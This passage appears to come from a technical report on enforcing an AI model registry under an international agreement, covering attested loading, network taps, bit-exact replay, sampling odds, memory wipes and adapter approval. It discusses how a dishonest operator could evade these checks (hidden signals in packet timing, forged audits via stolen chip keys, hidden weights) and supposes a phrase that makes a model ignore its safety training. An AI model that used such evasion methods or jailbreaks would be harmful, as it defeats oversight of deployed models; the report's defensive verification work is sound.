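The verifier cannot treat every long absence as cheating. In Kliukovkin's test, downloading a 140-gigabyte model took about 37 minutes, so an honest server may be away for nearly an hour. If each of the 200 servers is absent for one hour a month, the verifier has no evidence for 200 server-hours a month. Those scattered hours would be of little use for a large training run but enough to serve an unapproved model to a few people. The verifier could look for patterns, such as groups of servers that repeatedly go offline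 together.

The ledger can fail. CORDE's ledger copies its protected state across three machines and survives the loss of one. If too many machines fail together, a new ledger has to start with a new key and cannot authenticate the old records. Shiina and colleagues suggest adding copies for each user in the future. A verifier should keep its own copy.

### Three prototypes

Three research systems from 2026 already put model digests into signed evidence, though none was designed for a registry.

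Duddu and He wanted several parties to use a language model on private data without trusting the server or one another. Their software hashes the weights, including both the base model and an adapter they trained to resist leaks, and signs the result with the verifier's nonce:

σ_M = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce)

For each reply, it signs another digest that covers the instructions to the model, the private input, σ_M and the output. This lets a verifier connect a particular answer to a particular set of weights. The initial hash took 58 to 65 seconds for models with seven to nine billion weights, and the software reuses it for every later reply.

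KNOX similarly includes a digest of the weights in its evidence for each step a model performs. A KNOX agent may depend on several models, including one that plans the task, one that carries it out and one that judges whether an action complies with privacy law. The verifier checks each model's digest. KNOX also hashes the weights only once, at the beginning.

CORDE checks the model when the service starts instead of for each answer. Shiina and colleagues put the expected digests of the model's files inside the attested software package. A loader compares the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration with those digests before vLLM can read them. The quote covers the package, so it also covers the digests.

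All three systems fix their models at start-up and assume they don't change afterward. CORDE would be the hardest to adapt to swapping, because each new model requires a new software package with a different measurement, which everyone who checks the service must learn. A cluster that receives a thousand adapters a day could not work this way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that receives models as data, so the same attested program can serve many models and seldom needs to change. A registry would add the allowlist's root to that program's log.

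The Trusted Model Environment is closer to what a registry needs, because its digest is a value the software could update. But if one hash covers the base model and adapter together, each adapter change would require another minute of hashing. Separate digests for the base and each adapter would avoid that.

Li, Ma and Yan point out that loading the right adapter does not prove that the engine applied it. Signing every reply would also help with this weakness, because the signature could cover the adapter's registry entry and the scale the engine used. At 0.1 milliseconds per signature, signing the 7.61 requests per second in the S-LoRA test would take less than a thousandth of the server's time. The evidence would still be only as reliable as the attested engine, because the engine reports its own settings.

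### Commercial availability

Companies already run attested inference, mostly to assure customers that nobody else can read their prompts. Gloria Z lists designs from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil as being in production in June 2026. Shiina and colleagues also name Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing, citing a Microsoft post from September 2024.

Ansari (2026) is more cautious. *Beyond Training*, a September survey of 20 mechanisms for governing AI during inference, rates attested inference as "near-term", meaning that the technology exists but needs roughly two to three years of integration or scaling up. The rating is based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of 22 May. Google and Amazon rented out protected machines, but neither offered attested execution through its main service for calling AI models. According to Ansari, Anthropic and OpenAI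 "do not document confidential inference".

That is too strong in Anthropic's case, because it had published its design with Pattern Labs in June 2025. The document describes components and risks but does not announce a service that customers can use, so the rating still seems fair for the four companies' main services. It is too pessimistic for the market as a whole, partly because Ansari excluded Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service as largely a repackaging of OpenAI's. The situation may also have changed since May. Shiina and colleagues, citing OpenAI's September 2026 developer conference, describe work on confidential AI as under way at OpenAI and Anthropic.

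An operator does not have to wait for these companies. Shiina and colleagues built CORDE on rented Azure machines, including one with an H100 GPU in its protected mode, and ran a model with 32 billion weights. Cloud companies in the United States and China, including Google, Microsoft and Tencent, offer protected virtual machines. But a service that promises privacy only has to show that its current software cannot leak a customer's data. It has no reason to record every adapter it loads, so an operator would have to add the admission log and allowlist.

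Aarne argues that existing forms of attestation are a patchwork, and that governments need precise standards before they can mandate them or write them into agreements. A standard for registries would have to define the events in the log, the form of the list's root, and how quickly a server must answer a challenge. Ansari considers attested inference only partly effective against most of the adversaries in the survey, and finds no mechanism adequate against an operator with a state's resources.

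## Checking without trusting the operator's chips

The attestation chain for the law firm's adapter ends at a key inside a chip. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would have to trust a key that an American company put in the chip. An American inspector in China would face the same problem if the operator used Chinese chips.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could provide reliable checks even if both sides trusted the manufacturer. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's protected-computing and related security technologies. Engineers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after manufacture. Replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues think better chips might eventually overcome these problems, after major effort.

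Cankaya wants the field to stop pursuing chips that two rival states could both trust. He points to researchers who hid a malicious change in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. He also writes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

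His alternative is to let each side trust only its own computers and to connect them so that each can check the others. It assumes the operator will cheat only if detection is unlikely. The operator would have to escape detection every time, so checking a small random sample can be enough.

### One request through the system

The system exists only as a design. For one of the law firm's requests, it would work as follows:

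1. The operator divides the cluster into units of perhaps a few hundred accelerators. All traffic in and out of a unit passes a network tap, a device that copies data from a cable.
2. The request enters and the reply leaves. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets (the small pieces in which networks carry data) and sends out only the hashes.
3. A splitter made of fused glass fibres delivers the same hashes to the operator and the verifier, who both store them. The operator recomputes them to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
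4. The operator keeps the readable traffic and writes a record of which hashes cover which requests, replies and file loads.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must bring the matching traffic, with the details needed to repeat the work, into a sealed room in its own data centre.
6. At least three small computer clusters stand in that room. The operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each checks the traffic against the hashes, runs the request again and looks up the model on the approved list.
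7. The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, a minimal result leaves the room, and both sides see it.

The operator fails outright if it cannot produce traffic that matches a hash. If the re-run gives a different reply, or the three clusters disagree, the parties investigate.

Scher and Thiergart called the mutually trusted computers needed for re-running work "a tall order". Cankaya's room needs only computers that one party trusts, and even those can use untrusted accelerators for the heavy calculation. A small, simple trusted computer sends the accelerator the request but withholds the reply the operator claims, so a rigged accelerator cannot copy the expected answer and has to do the calculation.

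Parts of the system are close to existing products. Deutsche Börse used 60 network devices to capture and timestamp traffic at its Frankfurt exchange. According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, the firms Ulyssean and Amodo have built prototype taps for AI clusters. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap can be simple enough for inspectors to examine physically if it only collects evidence and leaves the analysis to other machines.

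A dishonest operator might also hide messages in packet timing or headers. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues specify a gateway that would erase such signals. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It would still need testing by people trying to defeat it.

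### What the taps record when an adapter moves

Cankaya does not work out how the design would handle a cluster that swaps adapters all day. Suppose a unit fetches the law firm's 20-megabyte adapter from storage outside the unit. The transfer would take about 13,500 packets of 1,500 bytes each. The parties would have to agree how many packets each hash covers. If each hash covered 1,000 packets, the adapter would spread over at least 14 hashes, some of which would also cover other customers' traffic.

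None of the tap's hashes would equal b25f…9a, the adapter's digest in the registry. If the unit fetched the same file the next day, the hashes would change, because ordinary network software divides data into packets differently each time. A verifier who holds only these hashes therefore cannot check them against the allowlist.

The operator's record has to link the traffic hashes to the files they cover. Cankaya calls this record a manifest, but "traffic manifest" more clearly distinguishes it from the list of files in a registry entry. A line might record that hashes 40,112 to 40,126 cover adapter b25f…9a. If the verifier challenges that range, the computers in the sealed room rebuild the file, compute its root and look it up in the registry. A false label would fail this check, so nobody has to trust the operator's labels.

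The tap does not record transfers inside a unit, such as LoRAServe's copies from one server's GPU to another's. Tapping those links as well would take a lot of storage. Baker and colleagues estimate that one tap on the connections between servers or chips would fill a one-terabyte disk every 0.1 to 10 seconds if it stored everything. The traffic is also mostly raw numbers that mean little without context.

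The gap matters little for an approved adapter, since its file crossed the tap when it first arrived. An adapter is harder to catch if someone trained it inside the unit or left it there before the tap was installed. Its replies would still have to leave through the tap, though, and if the operator attributes one to the law firm's adapter, re-running the request with that adapter will probably produce different text. So inside a unit, the check depends more on re-running requests than on recording loads. Neither method would catch results that never leave the unit, but those would be of limited use to the cheater.

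Cankaya puts his taps on the network that carries requests and replies, but large clusters often read weights from storage over a separate, faster network. If that second network extends beyond the unit, it needs its own taps, and engineers are still testing whether simple fibre splitters work at such speeds. An operator could avoid tapping the second network by putting a storage server inside each unit and filling it over the tapped link. A thousand new 100-megabyte adapters a day would total 100 gigabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second link could deliver in 80 seconds.

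A commenter on Cankaya's online version asked about transfers between data centres and suggested matching the hashes of what leaves one with the hashes of what enters the other. Cankaya called this a tricky edge case. Because packets may be grouped differently at each end, the parties would probably have to compare the rebuilt files instead.

### Running a request again

A verifier can compare two replies only if an honest re-run gives the same result. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on its design, its software and the size of the batch.

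Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the resulting differences are mostly predictable, though many engineers treat them as random noise. He ran standard versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers on rented Nvidia GPUs. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when he kept the GPU model, the software, the weights' number format, the division of work among GPUs and the batch size the same. Outputs also matched between two A100s from different cloud companies.

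Some models with weights rounded to integers were an exception. He traced the problem to a routine in which parallel threads added to the same number in an order that varied between runs. Switching routines fixed it. The number of other requests in a batch could change the values computed for a reply, but the content of those requests never did.

The operator would therefore log the batch size, a single integer, for each generation step. The other items seldom change. Serving many adapters at once would probably require logging more, because an engine may group requests by adapter, pad small adapters to a common rank or merge a popular one into the base model, and each of these can change the order of additions. The log would have to name the adapter for every request and record whether the engine had merged it.

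A verifier without Nvidia hardware could emulate it on an ordinary processor. Cankaya's program models several generations of Nvidia GPU and reproduced every bit of a full calculation by Qwen 3 4B, a model with four billion weights. The program is slow, but he did not optimise it. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that emulating AI chips takes around 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation.

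*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes an approximate check that starts with commitments to encrypted traffic. The operator then has to show that a permitted calculation predicts a randomly chosen output well. The better the prediction, the less room there is to smuggle out other results. This check tolerates small numerical differences, but it leaves some room for hidden messages, whereas exact replay would leave none.

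Replay also requires the exact adapter that served the request. A customer may replace an adapter every week under the same name, so the operator must keep each version. If new versions add up to 100 gigabytes a day, they would fill nine terabytes over 90 days and 36.5 terabytes over a year. Baker and colleagues quote a price of $90 for a two-terabyte disk, so one copy of the year's adapters would need 19 disks costing about $1,700.

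Privacy is likely to be the larger obstacle. Customers who delete an adapter will expect it to disappear, but the operator must keep it, along with the requests it served, for later checks. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping data for only a few days when nothing looks wrong, or letting large customers hold their own records. However, Cankaya wants verifiers to be able to recheck old records with better software, because a cheater would then have to anticipate future tests. The parties would have to choose a retention period, and an operator could safely delete an adapter only after that period had ended for every request the adapter served.

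### How many requests to check

Suppose a fraction f of all requests used an unlisted model. A randomly chosen request is clean with probability 1 − f, and n of them are all clean with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 0.1% and the verifier checks 3,000 requests, P = 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Requests checked | 1% use an unlisted model | 0.1% | 0.01% |
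|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% | 25.9% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% | 63.2% |

The formula does not include the total number of requests. If each of 200 servers handles 7.61 requests a second, as in the S-LoRA test, the cluster serves about 131 million requests a day, and checking 3,000 means re-running roughly one in 44,000. Checking 3,000 would give the same assurance for a cluster ten times as large.

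Small violations are much harder to find. If the operator sends 1,000 of those 131 million daily requests to a forbidden model, one day's sample of 3,000 has only a 2.3% chance of including any of them. The chance rises to about 50% over 30 days and 87% over 90 if the verifier draws a new sample every day. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm 1,000 requests a day could do.

The calculation assumes that the operator cannot predict or influence which requests the verifier will choose. It also assumes that every request crosses a tap, since the verifier cannot sample traffic that has no hash, and that the check always recognises an unlisted model. But two different models could easily give the same one-word reply. If half of the forbidden replies passed for this reason, the chance of detection in the first example would fall from 95% to 78%. Cankaya suggests also collecting hashes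 of the model's intermediate calculations, which would tell apart models that give the same answer.

One 100-megabyte adapter load produces as much traffic as 50,000 two-kilobyte replies, so a verifier that sampled hashes at random would often pick file loads. The verifier could use the traffic manifest to find replies, but should also test some hashes with other labels, because the operator could label forbidden replies "software update". Another commenter worried that the operator has too much influence over how workloads map to hashes and over the allowance for faults, and thought this "feels gameable". Sampling across all labels would answer part of that objection.

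Cankaya's backup plan replaces the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that let an operator show a calculation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. For a model with 13 billion weights, the research system zkLLM took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a calculation over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, making 3,000 proofs a day would occupy about 28 GPUs. However, these proofs work on whole numbers and cannot yet reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly. Cankaya describes combining the proofs with exact GPU rounding as an open and intricate problem.

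### Questions about what is in memory

Taps record data in transit, but a verifier may also want to know what a server holds in memory. In a memory challenge, the verifier asks for an unpredictable part of the data that the operator claims is in memory, and times the answer, because data stored elsewhere takes longer to fetch. Ordinary server memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds. Fetching the data from another server's memory takes one to two microseconds, and reading it from one of the fastest disks takes several.

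Adapters weaken this test. Harack and colleagues' 50-millisecond limit would catch a server that had to load another whole model, but a server could copy the right adapter from host memory after the question arrived and still answer in time. A much tighter limit might help, but an engine that scatters adapters over many memory pages would need time to collect the pieces. Asking about the copies in host memory would be more practical because they stay there longer.

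Cankaya believes timing could reveal whether an answer came from the server being checked or from a neighbour, but he knows of nobody who has demonstrated this over a network. Until somebody does, an operator could keep the approved weights on one server and let it answer for several others.

The verifier can also use challenges to erase a machine. It fills the memory with random data that cannot be compressed, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the operator has kept a hidden model, some of the random data will not fit, so some answers will be missing or late. Cankaya estimates that wiping all of a unit's volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, would take tens of minutes, and wiping its disks would take hours. To stop a server from using storage elsewhere, the verifier would have to disconnect it physically or rely on the undemonstrated timing test.

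A wipe would deal with weights that were already in a unit when the taps arrived, and with software the operator ran while a server was supposedly down. It would be too disruptive for daily use, since the unit must stop serving customers and reload everything. Wiping the volatile memory for half an hour each month would take 0.07% of a unit's time. Five hours for the disks would raise that to about 0.8%, plus the time to reload. The verifier could choose units at random without warning, although customers would notice unless the operator had spare capacity.

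### Telling a fault from a violation

A mismatch between a reply and its re-run, like a mismatched digest, may have an innocent cause, such as a faulty chip or a mistake in the operator's log. Baker and colleagues cite two studies, from 2011 and 2015, that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of device operation. At that rate, the 200 servers would have less than one error every two years if each had eight accelerators. Modern accelerators may fail more often, but even a thousand times as many errors would spoil only about one reply a day, and a sample of 3,000 out of 131 million would almost never include it. The exception is an error in the stored weights, which could affect every reply until the server reloaded them.

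Mistakes in the log are likely to cause more trouble. If the operator recorded the wrong adapter version for 0.1% of requests, a daily sample of 3,000 would produce three innocent mismatches on average. Sampling detects these errors as readily as it detects cheating at the same rate, so an operator would need to keep its error rate well below the rate of cheating that the verifier hopes to detect.

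Exact replay helps sort these cases. If the law firm's current adapter does not reproduce a reply but last week's version does, bit for bit, and that version was on the list at the time, the mistake was almost certainly in the log. The size of a mismatch is also a clue. In Cankaya's tests, changing the number format of the weights had the largest effect on the results, and changing the batch size had one of the smallest. If no approved combination reproduces the reply, the verifier has reason to look further.

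Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could respond in stages. It would first ask for an explanation, then take larger samples from the suspicious servers. If doubts remained, it could ask for more intrusive inspection and, in an extreme case, demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. Cankaya also wants an agreed procedure, one that always ends in a finding of either technical error or malice, but his draft omits the details. He also recommends a fixed limit on faults in the sealed room, because a verifier's computer could be rigged to fail as a way of revealing one bit of the operator's secrets, and repeated failures would reveal more.

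Readers of the online version questioned Cankaya on both replay and attribution. One argued that exact replay would force operators to freeze all their software or keep revalidating it, and that serious work would move to unmonitored hardware. Cankaya replied that repeatable results are already normal for inference, and pointed to DeepSeek's V4 models, whose results stay the same even when the batch size changes. The reader accepted this for inference but maintained that training was harder. Repeatable inference is most of what a registry needs under a halt that allows only inference.

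The same reader also objected that a cheater could let his violations be sampled if he kept them about as frequent as the system's false alarms, because the verifier would learn to ignore them. Cankaya's plan to have AI "inspector agents" judge what customers use a model for seems especially vulnerable, since such judgements are bound to produce false alarms. Checking a digest against a list requires no judgement, as Cankaya points out, so a registry avoids that source of error. It would still face the three innocent mismatches a day in the example above. The parties could measure the usual number of innocent mismatches before an agreement took effect by running the system on clusters that inspectors from both sides watched closely.

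## Admitting, updating and revoking entries without stopping commercial service

Checking a digest against a list of approved hashes takes no judgement, but somebody has to decide what goes on the list. A cluster that receives a thousand new adapters a day needs a thousand of those decisions, and customers expect service within minutes.

Suppose the law firm retrains its contract adapter and uploads version 8 at ten o'clock on a Tuesday. The entry for the new version would go through six stages:

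1. Submission: the cloud company computes the root of the files and sends the registry the entry's fields, with whatever evidence the rules require.
2. Decision: the authority, or somebody acting for it, accepts or refuses the entry and signs the result.
3. Distribution: servers receive the entry in the next allowlist, or as a signed ticket attached to the adapter.
4. Use: loaders admit the adapter and log the admission.
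5. Expiry: the entry lapses on a set date unless somebody renews it.
6. Revocation: the authority withdraws the entry early, and servers must stop using the adapter.

Most of the delay in admitting an entry would come from deciding whether to approve it. The authority could approve every adapter before use, register adapters immediately and audit them later, or let accredited companies sign entries themselves.

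### Approval before use

Apple runs a service of this kind, called notarization, for Mac software distributed outside its App Store. A developer uploads the program, Apple's servers check it automatically, and Apple issues a ticket that macOS looks for when a user first opens it. According to Apple's *Customizing the notarization workflow*, the service notarizes most software within five minutes and 98% within 15.

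At those speeds, the law firm's adapter would be in service by about 10:15 in 49 cases out of 50. Among a thousand adapters, the other 2% would be 20 slow cases a day. If each took a reviewer two hours, the authority would need five full-time reviewers for this one cluster.

Apple also advises developers to submit no more than 75 times a day, and a cloud company submitting a thousand adapters in a day would exceed that 13 times over. In the forum thread *Notarization stuck "In Progress" then vanishes ("Submission does not exist")* (2026), an Apple support engineer explains that when the service picks out a submission for further analysis, the developer's later submissions wait too. If a cloud company submitted all its customers' adapters through one account, one adapter picked out for analysis would hold up every adapter submitted after it. A registry should therefore give each customer a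 separate queue.

The developer who started that thread turned out to have a different problem. A 406-megabyte upload had failed partway, but the service kept showing it as in progress, and the developer spent two days looking for the cause. A registry could prevent such confusion by returning a digest of the data it received.

Large files take longer to notarize. In *Notarization taking 3.5–4.5 hours for large macOS apps*, another developer reports waiting that long for programs of about 100 gigabytes and complains that the wait delays urgent fixes. This is one user's report, but a large base model is roughly the same size.

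Notarization is an imperfect guide to how much work it takes to check weights. In a 2019 presentation, Apple stressed that it is "not an app review". Automated checks can look for known malicious code in a program, but weights contain no code to scan, so the authority would have to run the model and examine its answers. Apple also advises developers to leave huge data files out of their submissions, and an adapter consists almost entirely of such data.

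A short automatic evaluation might still fit into 15 minutes. Chen and colleagues found that a GPU took 13 milliseconds to generate one token for each of 32 short requests. At that speed, a test of 1,000 questions with 200-token answers would take about 83 seconds, and testing 1,000 adapters would take one GPU 23 hours. Larger models would need more hardware. Evaluations that give a model tools and hours to work would take far longer, so an authority would probably reserve them for base models.

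### Registration first, audit later

Certificate Transparency records certificates quickly and leaves the checking until afterwards. Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and browsers expect those companies to enter them in public logs. Logs don't check whether a company should have issued a certificate, but the owner of a web address can use them to notice a certificate it never requested.

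In July 2026, Cloudflare reported that its Nimbus2026 log held 5.5 billion entries and was growing by 610,214 an hour. Its average response time over the previous 90 days was 158 milliseconds. At that growth rate, a log would take in a day's thousand adapters in about six seconds.

Promised deadlines have caused certificate logs more trouble than volume has. In the original design, a log could return a signed receipt at once and promise to include the certificate within a set period, usually 24 hours. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) explains that several important logs missed the deadline, and that browsers can stop trusting a log that does. Aas writes for Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that has moved to a design in which the log issues a receipt only after it has taken in the certificate. In the discussion thread *Embedded SCT distribution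 dashboard*, started by Valsorda (2026), John Schanck puts the limit for these newer logs at one minute in most cases. Schanck adds that the delay also affects CRLite, which tells Firefox which certificates have been revoked, because a certificate's status becomes visible there only after that period has passed.

Under a similar rule, the law firm's adapter could be in service at 10:01. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes a small prototype that works roughly this way. When fine-tuning ends, the software hashes the checkpoint, signs the digest through Sigstore and records it in an append-only log with the training date and identifiers for the dataset and safety policy. The server does not load the model if the digest, the signature or any of these details fails its check. The developer supplies the details, so the log proves only that somebody stated them at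 a certain time.

Before an audit, one GPU working at the rate in the S-LoRA test could answer 657,000 requests a day with a forbidden adapter. If the authority audited a random tenth of new adapters, a single forbidden one would have a 90% chance of not being audited. An operator who registered 22 forbidden adapters would have about a 90% chance of having at least one audited.

Cankaya uses a condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, under which cheating is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. With a one-in-ten audit, the penalty would have to exceed ten times the operator's expected gain from one forbidden adapter. The 83-second test is quick enough to run on every adapter within a day, which would leave the random sample for slower, more careful examinations.

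Someone must also read the log. *Rate Limiting Issues with DigiCert CT Logs* (Le Bihan, 2025), written by a volunteer log reader, describes a log that grew by about 2,700 entries a minute. Keeping up took at least 0.174 requests a second, but the operator allowed only 0.15 to 0.18, so a reader who fell behind could not reliably catch up. A registry with a thousand new entries a day would not have this problem unless its host deliberately restricted access.

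Outsiders do find mistakes when they can read the log. After a faulty certificate came to light on a mailing list, SSLMate searched for others in its database of every certificate log, as its founder recounts in *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*. But certificates are readable, and their owners have a reason to look for forgeries. An outside reader can't learn what a private adapter does from its digest, so volunteers could not police a registry as they do certificates. The authority would need access to the adapters, or some substitute for it.

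The authority could also use both rules and sort submissions by how much computation their training used. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes monitoring training runs above 10²² operations and banning those above 10²⁴. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. Training an adapter for a seven-billion-weight model on ten million tokens would therefore take about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 1/24,000 of the monitoring threshold. The authority could register such adapters immediately and require approval for anything near the threshold. It would need evidence that the declared amount of computation was accurate.

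### Delegated signing

Linux developers have relied on delegated signing for years. When a PC with Secure Boot switches on, its firmware runs only programs signed with a trusted key, which on most PCs is one of Microsoft's. Linux distributions release new boot software too often to send every version to Microsoft, so Microsoft signs a small program called a shim, which contains the distribution's own certificate. The shim then accepts whatever the distribution signs.

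A registry authority could likewise accredit a cloud company, which would test its customers' adapters and sign the entries itself. The law firm's adapter would go into service as soon as the company's tests finished, perhaps at 10:05. The authority would do some spot checks.

Such a delegation can last a long time. In July 2026, the security company ESET reported 11 forgotten shims that Microsoft had signed. Most PCs had trusted them until Microsoft revoked them that June. Each shim accepted further programs, from fewer than ten to nearly a hundred, including some with well-known security holes. On a PC without the June revocation, an attacker could replace an up-to-date shim with one of the old ones and use it to start malicious software.

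Delegated signing has a more basic problem under a treaty, because the verifier doubts the honesty of the accredited cloud company, which could sign a forbidden adapter and run it. The authority could reduce this risk by limiting what a delegated signature covers, for example to low-rank adapters on listed base models for at most 30 days. The loader would enforce those limits and reject any delegated entry until it appeared in a log that the verifier could read. Even so, delegating to someone other than the operator, such as a testing laboratory that both sides accept, would make more sense.

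| Admission rule | The law firm's adapter, uploaded at 10:00 | The authority's work on 1,000 adapters a day | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | In service by about 10:15 in 98% of cases, at Apple's speeds | 1,000 tests, about 20 of them slow | Slow cases and outages hold up customers |
| Registration, with later audit | In service at about 10:01 | 1,000 quick tests afterwards, or a sample | A forbidden adapter runs until an audit finds it |
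| Delegated signing | In service when the signer's tests finish | Accreditation and spot checks | The signer approves its own violations |

### An urgent fix to a shared base model

The admission rule matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose researchers discover that a short phrase makes the cluster's base model ignore its safety training, and the developer has corrected weights the same evening. Under a halt on training, the corrected model would count as a new model, so the agreement would have to permit such repairs in advance.

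Under approval before use, the faulty model would stay in service until the corrected one had been fully evaluated, unless the authority kept an emergency procedure with its own staff. Registration with later audit would let the operator deploy the fix as soon as the log returned a receipt. A delegated signer could be equally quick, but it probably could not approve base models. Operators could abuse an emergency procedure by presenting any new model as a repair, so the authority could require an audit of every emergency entry within a few days and withdraw those that failed.

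Each adapter's entry identifies its base model by digest, and the corrected weights have a new digest, so none of the cluster's adapters would load on the corrected model until their entries changed. A company with a thousand adapters would need two weeks to resubmit them at Apple's recommended pace of 75 a day. The authority could instead sign one statement that the new root replaces the old one in every entry. The adapters would then run on weights slightly different from those they were trained on, so somebody should test the busiest ones first. At Company X, testing the five adapters that receive most of one model's requests would take less than an hour.

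The order of updates matters too. SecurityWeek relays advice from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, to install new trusted programs before applying a Secure Boot revocation list. Machines updated in the opposite order may reject the new software. A registry would likewise need to distribute the corrected model before revoking the faulty one, unless the fault was dangerous enough to justify stopping the service.

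### Testing weights without disclosing them

All these rules assume that somebody can test an adapter, but the law firm may refuse to show its adapter to a foreign authority. Imamura's security workshop paper *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a possible solution, which is to run the test inside a TEE and release only the result.

The program that runs the test, called the auditor, must be public, so anyone can work out the measurement it should have. For private weights, the procedure would be:

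1. The owner gives the weights to the auditor, which runs in a protected virtual machine with a protected GPU.
2. The auditor hashes the weights and runs a benchmark with published settings.
3. It puts the digest, the settings and the score into a record, and the hardware signs the record's digest together with the auditor's measurement.
4. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the measurement belongs to the public auditor.
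5. When the model is in service, an attested server reports the digest of the weights it has loaded, and the verifier compares it with the digest in the record.

Written out, and leaving aside some optional fields, the record for an adapter with files S is

d = (H(S), settings, result)

and the hardware signs H(d). The verifier learns that the adapter with digest b25f…9a got a certain score on a certain test and, apart from that, nothing about its contents. For the law firm's adapter, the settings would also have to name the base model, because an adapter cannot run alone.

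The signed result needs no fresh nonce, and one audit can serve any number of machines. This would suit a registry well, because the authority could check the result once and add the digest to the list. Imamura considers zero-knowledge proofs too slow for work of this size, whereas a TEE adds only a constant-factor overhead to the test.

The idea is much more developed for software than for models. Imamura's prototype runs a security scanner called Bandit on Python code inside Intel's older SGX technology and produces the signed result, but he only sketches the case of private model weights.

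He also points out that an owner can run many audits and show only the good results. The authority should therefore prescribe the benchmark and its settings instead of accepting any certificate the owner submits. An owner can also train an adapter to do well on a published benchmark, so part of the test should probably stay secret until the auditor runs it.

Whoever hosts the auditor could attack it physically. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracts a machine's signing keys by tapping its memory connections with equipment costing less than a thousand dollars. With those keys, a host could forge any audit result. He recommends a neutral host and suggests cloud companies, which have no stake in the result when a software firm wants to convince its customers. Under a treaty, the cloud company may be the operator under inspection, so the auditor would have to run at a site that both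 sides guard.

When a manufacturer withdraws trust from a vulnerable version of its technology, the certificates issued under that version fail, and somebody has to repeat the audits. A cluster that adds a thousand adapters a day would accumulate 365,000 audits in a year. Repeating them at 83 seconds each would take about 350 GPU-days, or three and a half days on 100 GPUs. The authority would need a transition period in which old certificates remained valid, or a single security announcement could stop every private adapter.

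### What the entries reveal

A digest hides an adapter's contents but still identifies the file. Anyone with a copy of a public model can hash it and search the registry for the result. If two operators list the same digest, a reader can see that they use the same file. Entry dates reveal when a company released a new product and how often it retrains. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service could learn a good deal from this.

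A salted commitment hides the identity. The operator picks a random 32-byte number s, the salt, and the registry lists

c = H(s ‖ d)

instead of the digest d. The salt travels with the adapter, so the loader can compute c and find it on the list. Another operator with the same adapter would pick another salt, and the two entries would have nothing visible in common.

Using a fresh salt for every file makes revocation harder. If the authority learns that the adapter with digest d is dangerous, it cannot tell which entries commit to d. It would have to ask every operator to reveal the digest behind each commitment, and operators that had registered the adapter would have the most reason to delay. Giving each operator one secret key instead of per-file salts would solve most of the problem. The authority, or attested software that holds the keys, could then compute the entry each operator would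 have for that adapter, which takes 50 hashes for 50 operators. Readers still couldn't match entries between operators, although the holder of the keys could.

Hiding when entries are added requires publishing them in regular batches. The registry might publish exactly 20 entries every ten minutes and fill empty places with random values. A thousand real entries a day would average about seven per batch, and readers could not tell a busy day from a quiet one. The authority would have to keep a private record of which entries were filler so that auditors don't waste time on them. Customers would wait five minutes longer on average, unless the authority returned a signed ticket immediately and published the entry in the next batch. Certificate Transparency originally used the same arrangement, but here the deadline would be short enough to check.

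### Revocation and rollback

Secure Boot shows that revocation can be slow. A PC's firmware keeps one list of trusted keys and digests and another, called dbx, of forbidden ones. ESET reported 11 old shim bootloaders on 16 February 2026, but their digests were not added to dbx until 9 June, 113 days later. The parties had first agreed to a date of 19 May, then postponed it.

Microsoft has taken much longer to revoke its own vulnerable boot programs. It began in May 2023, and by August 2026 it had still not announced when the revocation would become compulsory. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) gives some reasons for caution. The revocation cannot be undone on a PC that keeps using Secure Boot, even by reformatting the disk. Some manufacturers' firmware fails to apply it. Afterwards, certain virtual machines will not start and old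 recovery disks stop working.

Space has been another obstacle. PCs typically reserve 32 kilobytes for dbx, and the 150 digests and three certificates added after a single incident in 2020 took up about 10 of them. Linux and Windows developers have since added version numbers, so a machine can refuse every release below a certain number without storing a digest for each one.

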